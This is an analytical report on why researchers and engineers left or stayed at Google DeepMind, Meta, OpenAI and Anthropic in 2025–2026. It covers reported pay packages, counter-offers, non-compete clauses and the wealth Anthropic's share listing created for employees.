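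Dean had been at Google for 27 years. He and his colleagues left on the day that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control of the lab. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) dates this to 5 August. Other senior staff had already left to found companies. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left earlier in the year after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked with him on AlphaGo, co-founded Reflection AI in 2024. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that researchers who start companies often take friends with them.

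Meta also lost some infrastructure specialists to OpenAI, Anthropic and start-ups around the time of its layoffs on 20 May, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. One engineer, expecting a 50% chance of losing their job, began looking for work several weeks before the layoffs. They received offers, and Meta kept them on. If they then left, the records would show a resignation, although the threat of layoffs prompted it. Zeki's ratio of 3 for Meta covers 2025, so it excludes these departures.

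Anthropic lost some prominent staff in the autumn. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training its models and had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September with a warning about uncontrollable, self-improving AI, according to The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026). Cat Wu, who led product work on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, joined OpenAI in November. She was one of three important people to leave the Claude Code team within two weeks, as TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported.

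Zeki's data end in August, so they can't show whether these exits were part of a wider change. A lab that hires 22 people for each one it loses can still lose several well-known people in a month. Anthropic's stock market listing later in November could matter more. On the day trading began, Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires. People with that much money can afford to leave, but those with unvested shares still have a reason to stay. Newly listed companies commonly bar staff from selling shares for several months, so any effect may not appear until 2027.

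### Why researchers left DeepMind

After Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves, Fortune (2026) recalled that DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left. Three current and two former employees gave Fortune several reasons for the departures: large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

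Some researchers also disliked DeepMind's turn towards products. A former engineer said people who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors within a year, some of them to work related to Gemini. In April 2025, the newspaper had reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back some sensitive work on generative AI for six months. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

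Hurd pointed out that DeepMind's hiring position worsened as the publication rules tightened, but that is weak evidence that the rules caused this. The ratio was falling from a 2023 peak that the Google Brain merger may have inflated. The published figures give only the ratio's first and last values, which are not enough to tell whether the decline sped up after the new rules.

The leavers' destinations are more informative. At least 60% of recent leavers chose Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which, like DeepMind, build commercial products and have reasons to keep valuable methods secret. Someone who wanted above all to publish freely or avoid product work would have little reason to choose them. The leavers' specialisms fit this too. If the turn to Gemini had mainly driven out people who wanted open-ended science, DeepMind should have lost ground in machine learning for science. Instead, it gained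 ground there and lost ground in language models, the skill its rivals most wanted to hire for.

Pay and the prospects of rival labs therefore probably explain more of the moves to competitors than publication limits do. The turn to products better explains the departures of researchers like Silver, who left to set up their own labs, and perhaps those of some of the AlphaFold team. Even in these cases, its influence is hard to separate from that of money, because investors were offering founders more than $1 billion to start work.

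## What did Meta's 2025 hiring campaign show about pay and staying?

Money may explain many moves between labs, and Meta's hiring campaign of mid-2025 is the closest thing to a test of whether it also keeps people. Meta had fallen behind its rivals in AI. In June it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplied training data to several leading labs, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Field's Verge article *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that the division had thousands of people because Meta gave the new name to its whole AI organisation. The best-known recruits joined a much smaller team inside it, TBD Lab, which trains the largest models.

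Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, and hired up to ten people from OpenAI, according to Field. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the division on 30 June in a memo that named eleven new recruits, seven of them from OpenAI.

### The reported packages

Meta's campaign became famous for pay figures ranging from $100 million to $1.5 billion. The $100 million figure came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was competing with Meta for the same people. WIRED, Bloomberg, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported the others.

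| Sum | Who reported it | Offered or accepted | Period | Did Meta dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses | Altman, June 2025 | Offers to OpenAI staff; Altman said none of his best people had accepted | Paid on joining | Yes. Its technology chief said only a few senior people could get such sums, and not simply as signing bonuses |
| Up to $300 million | WIRED, July 2025 | Offers to leading researchers | Four years | Yes |
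| More than $200 million | Bloomberg, July 2025 | Accepted by Ruoming Pang, from Apple | Several years | No known dispute |
| About $250 million | New York Times, July 2025 | Accepted by Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher | Four years | No known dispute |
| Up to $1.5 billion | Wall Street Journal, August 2025 | Refused by Andrew Tulloch, of Thinking Machines Lab | At least six years | Yes. A spokesman called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

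Only two of the five figures are for packages that someone reportedly accepted. Later accounts sometimes confuse offers with accepted pay. Field, for example, presents the $300 million as pay that Meta handed out, but WIRED reported it as the most Meta had offered. The $1.5 billion figure depended on top bonuses and a steep rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch did join Meta in October, on undisclosed terms.

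WIRED reported that more than $100 million of the $300 million four-year package would come in the first year, compared with $75 million if it were spread evenly. That leaves an average of less than $67 million for each of the other three years. Paying so much early is a good way to persuade someone to join, but it does less to keep them, because they already have the largest payment after twelve months.

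### One departure, three or eight

By the end of August 2025, press reports gave three different counts of departures from Meta. WIRED confirmed three resignations, including two researchers who returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Business Insider counted at least eight departures, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Already Bleeding AI Talent Two Months Into Hiring Spree*. Meta told The Verge that only one active member of TBD Lab had left.

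All three counts can be right. Meta counted only departures of people who had started work in TBD Lab, so it counted only Ethan Knight. It said that the other two researchers, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, never took up roles there. Business Insider counted eight departures from the whole division, including engineers, a senior product leader and people who had been at Meta for years. Chaya Nayak, for example, left for OpenAI after almost nine years, so her departure isn't evidence of whether the new recruits stayed.

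Retention cohorts normally leave out people who accept a job but never start it, so a company that lost half its recruits before their first day could still report perfect retention.

None of the counts can be used as an attrition rate. SignalFire put annual attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. At that rate, a division of 2,000 people would lose about 30 in two months, so the eight departures Business Insider reported must be only the ones reporters noticed. In a small team, each resignation changes the rate sharply. If TBD Lab had 50 members, one departure in two months would be equivalent to 12% a year, which is ordinary, and three would be equivalent to 36%, which would mean serious trouble.

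Counts of departures don't include people who nearly left. Shengjia Zhao, who had come from OpenAI, reportedly signed paperwork to return there before Meta named him the division's chief scientist.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many of the 2025 recruits were still at Meta a year later. In August 2026 Axios wrote that several had left quickly, some for OpenAI, but gave no number. The campaign therefore shows that very large offers can recruit people from rival labs and that some will leave anyway, but not whether Meta's recruits stayed longer or left sooner than other researchers.

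### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI raised pay for many people at once. One of its executives compared Meta's recruiting to a burglary and told staff that the company was reviewing their compensation. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards, paid over two years. These ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million for the most sought-after people. The Wall Street Journal later put OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, or about $6 billion for a workforce of roughly 4,000. The $300 million package that WIRED reported came to $75 million a year, as much as the average annual stock pay of 50 OpenAI employees combined.

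OpenAI's faster vesting, by contrast, was more use for attracting recruits than for keeping them.

Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Big Technology podcast in July 2025 that the company assigns each employee a level and pays everyone at that level the same. He thought it unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick them. He also said Anthropic had lost fewer people to Meta than other labs had.

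The argument for the policy is practical as well as moral. A company that gives raises only to people with outside offers encourages everyone else to get one. But a company that follows the policy will sometimes lose someone it could have kept for less than a replacement would cost.

Labs can also use non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor after they leave, but only in some places. California voids these clauses, and since 2024 it has done so even when they were signed in other states, so a researcher in San Francisco can leave Meta and start at OpenAI within days. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had clauses of six months for some of its UK staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, who stayed on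 full pay. Such clauses delay departures and make researchers less attractive to new employers, but they don't make unhappy researchers like their jobs more.

### Meta's counter-offers in 2026

A year after the campaign, Meta was struggling to keep its existing engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Meta laid off 10% of its staff while revenue and profit were at record highs, and moved 20–30% of its software engineers to data labelling for AI with almost no notice. Many engineers started looking for other jobs, including some who hadn't been reassigned.

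Meta had not usually made counter-offers to engineers who resigned, but it began offering them extra shares. The newsletter spoke to seven senior engineers who had received these offers, which were worth from $400,000 to more than $1 million and mostly vested over three years. The largest went to engineers with job offers from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the seven knew of a similar grant to anyone more junior.

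The newsletter confirmed three cases in which Meta offered more than $1 million in shares, vesting over four years, to an engineer who had a job offer from Anthropic. Two of the engineers refused and left. The third accepted, then went to Anthropic a month later and forfeited the grant.

These three cases are anecdotes, and engineers who took the shares and stayed were probably less likely to talk to a newsletter about resignations. The cases also don't show that money had stopped mattering, because Anthropic's shares might have been worth more. A grant of $1 million over four years is $250,000 a year. An engineer who joined Anthropic with $4 million of shares at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion would have gained roughly $1 million in six months. The company was worth $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day on the stock market in November, and each existing share had gained roughly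 a quarter after allowing for the new shares.

Another case is better evidence that management matters. An engineer whom Meta had moved to data labelling disliked the work enough to accept a job at Google for less pay. When the engineer resigned, Meta offered a large grant. The engineer showed the figure to Google, which raised its offer above Meta's, and Meta lost the engineer anyway. Anthropic's policy avoids this sort of bargaining.

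The infrastructure engineer who had expected a 50% chance of losing their job also responded to management. After a reorganisation brought a supportive new boss, the engineer turned down Google and a start-up and decided to stay at Meta. The engineer resigned a month later, after the start-up's founder had spent more time with them and offered considerably more equity. The engineer was also still worried about another round of layoffs in 2027. Money, management and job security all played a part, though even the engineer might not know how much each mattered.

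Some of Meta's staff, meanwhile, would soon have less financial reason to stay because their old share grants were running out. The share price was around $200 in March 2022 and about $540 when the newsletter appeared. An engineer granted $200,000 a year in shares at the 2022 price would receive 1,000 shares a year, now worth $540,000. If a new grant worth $200,000 a year replaced the old one, the engineer's annual pay would fall by $340,000. Engineers at Meta disagreed about whether many colleagues would leave at that point. At least one had already agreed to delay resigning until the end of the year, after managers hinted at a large new grant.

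### Computing power, publishing and values

Axios reports that top researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what their lab builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A shortage of computing power can't explain much of Meta's trouble keeping researchers, because the company expected to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025, largely on data centres. It is a more plausible reason to leave a start-up, or a team inside Meta that had to wait behind TBD Lab.

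Freedom to publish might explain some departures from FAIR, Meta's long-established research group. FAIR's leader, Joelle Pineau, left in May 2025, and Wang's reorganisation in August gave the group the job of supplying ideas for TBD Lab's models. But freedom to publish can hardly explain the moves from Meta to OpenAI or from DeepMind to rival labs.

Values affect who joins. People in the industry told Field that some researchers had turned Meta down because they wanted an employer that shared their values, whether those concerned AI safety, AI's effects on society or developing the technology as fast as possible. Turning down an offer is stronger evidence of this than professing belief in the mission, because it means giving up money. But how much a researcher gives up depends on what they already have, and researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic held shares that were rising quickly in value.

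Axios also reports that some researchers expect AI to automate much of their work and fear that their bargaining power may not last. Anyone who believes this should prefer money now to shares that vest in four years, and has more reason to accept the next large offer.

### Mission and money at Anthropic

Mission and money are hardest to separate at Anthropic. One unnamed source told Axios that Amodei had expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. Retention figures can't show whether the concern is justified, because for several years people have had both reasons to stay.

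Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts the company's value at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. By its first day of trading, the company was worth about 20 times the March figure, or perhaps 15 times per share after allowing for new shares sold to investors. An employee with $5 million of shares in March 2025 would have ended up with about $75 million, as much as Meta's $300 million offer would have paid in an average year. Employees who refused Meta on principle and those who were betting on Anthropic's shares would both have stayed and become rich, so we can't infer their motives from the fact that they stayed.

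Nobody could be sure of that result in the summer of 2025, so turning down a large Meta package still took some conviction. It is hard to tell whether that conviction was about Anthropic's mission or its shares, because people who believe that Anthropic will build the most important technology of the century, and do it more safely than its rivals, will probably also expect its shares to do well.

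Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company listed its shares, describes the mission's legal basis. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Employees other than the co-founders also receive a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets them vote on a few matters, which may give them a sense of influence.

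The ordinary shares and options can. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, the total value was

1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 = $235 billion

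Anthropic had around 5,300 employees on 30 September, which works out to about $44 million each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) also gives an average of over $40 million. The typical employee has far less. Cameron cites an outside estimate that 600 early employees had at least $100 million and that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, which would put the median at around $10 million.

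The headcount is consistent with other figures. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. Sacra's figures imply total revenue of about $35.3 billion for that period, and dividing this by revenue per employee gives roughly 5,350 people. Neither Cameron nor Fried reports an attrition rate from the filing, and US rules don't require companies to disclose one.

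Companies normally set an option's exercise price at the share's value on the day they grant the option, so the roughly $80 that an average option was worth at the offer price came entirely from growth in the share's value since then. Anyone who left before their options vested would lose that gain, but they would keep the shares they already owned. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, which would be about $1 million before tax for someone with $10 million. Many had a chance to become rich enough to quit even before the listing, because in February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5–6 billion of shares.

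The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fore. This is some evidence that money isn't their main motive, although each would still have about $4 billion. It is weak evidence about the motives of the other 5,300.

SignalFire's 80% retention figure has the same problem. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in May 2023, when the last members of that cohort joined, and at 15 times as much two years later. Members of the cohort took more risk in joining than later recruits did, which suggests that many of them believed in the mission. But by the time they had to decide whether to stay, they also had a lot of money to lose.
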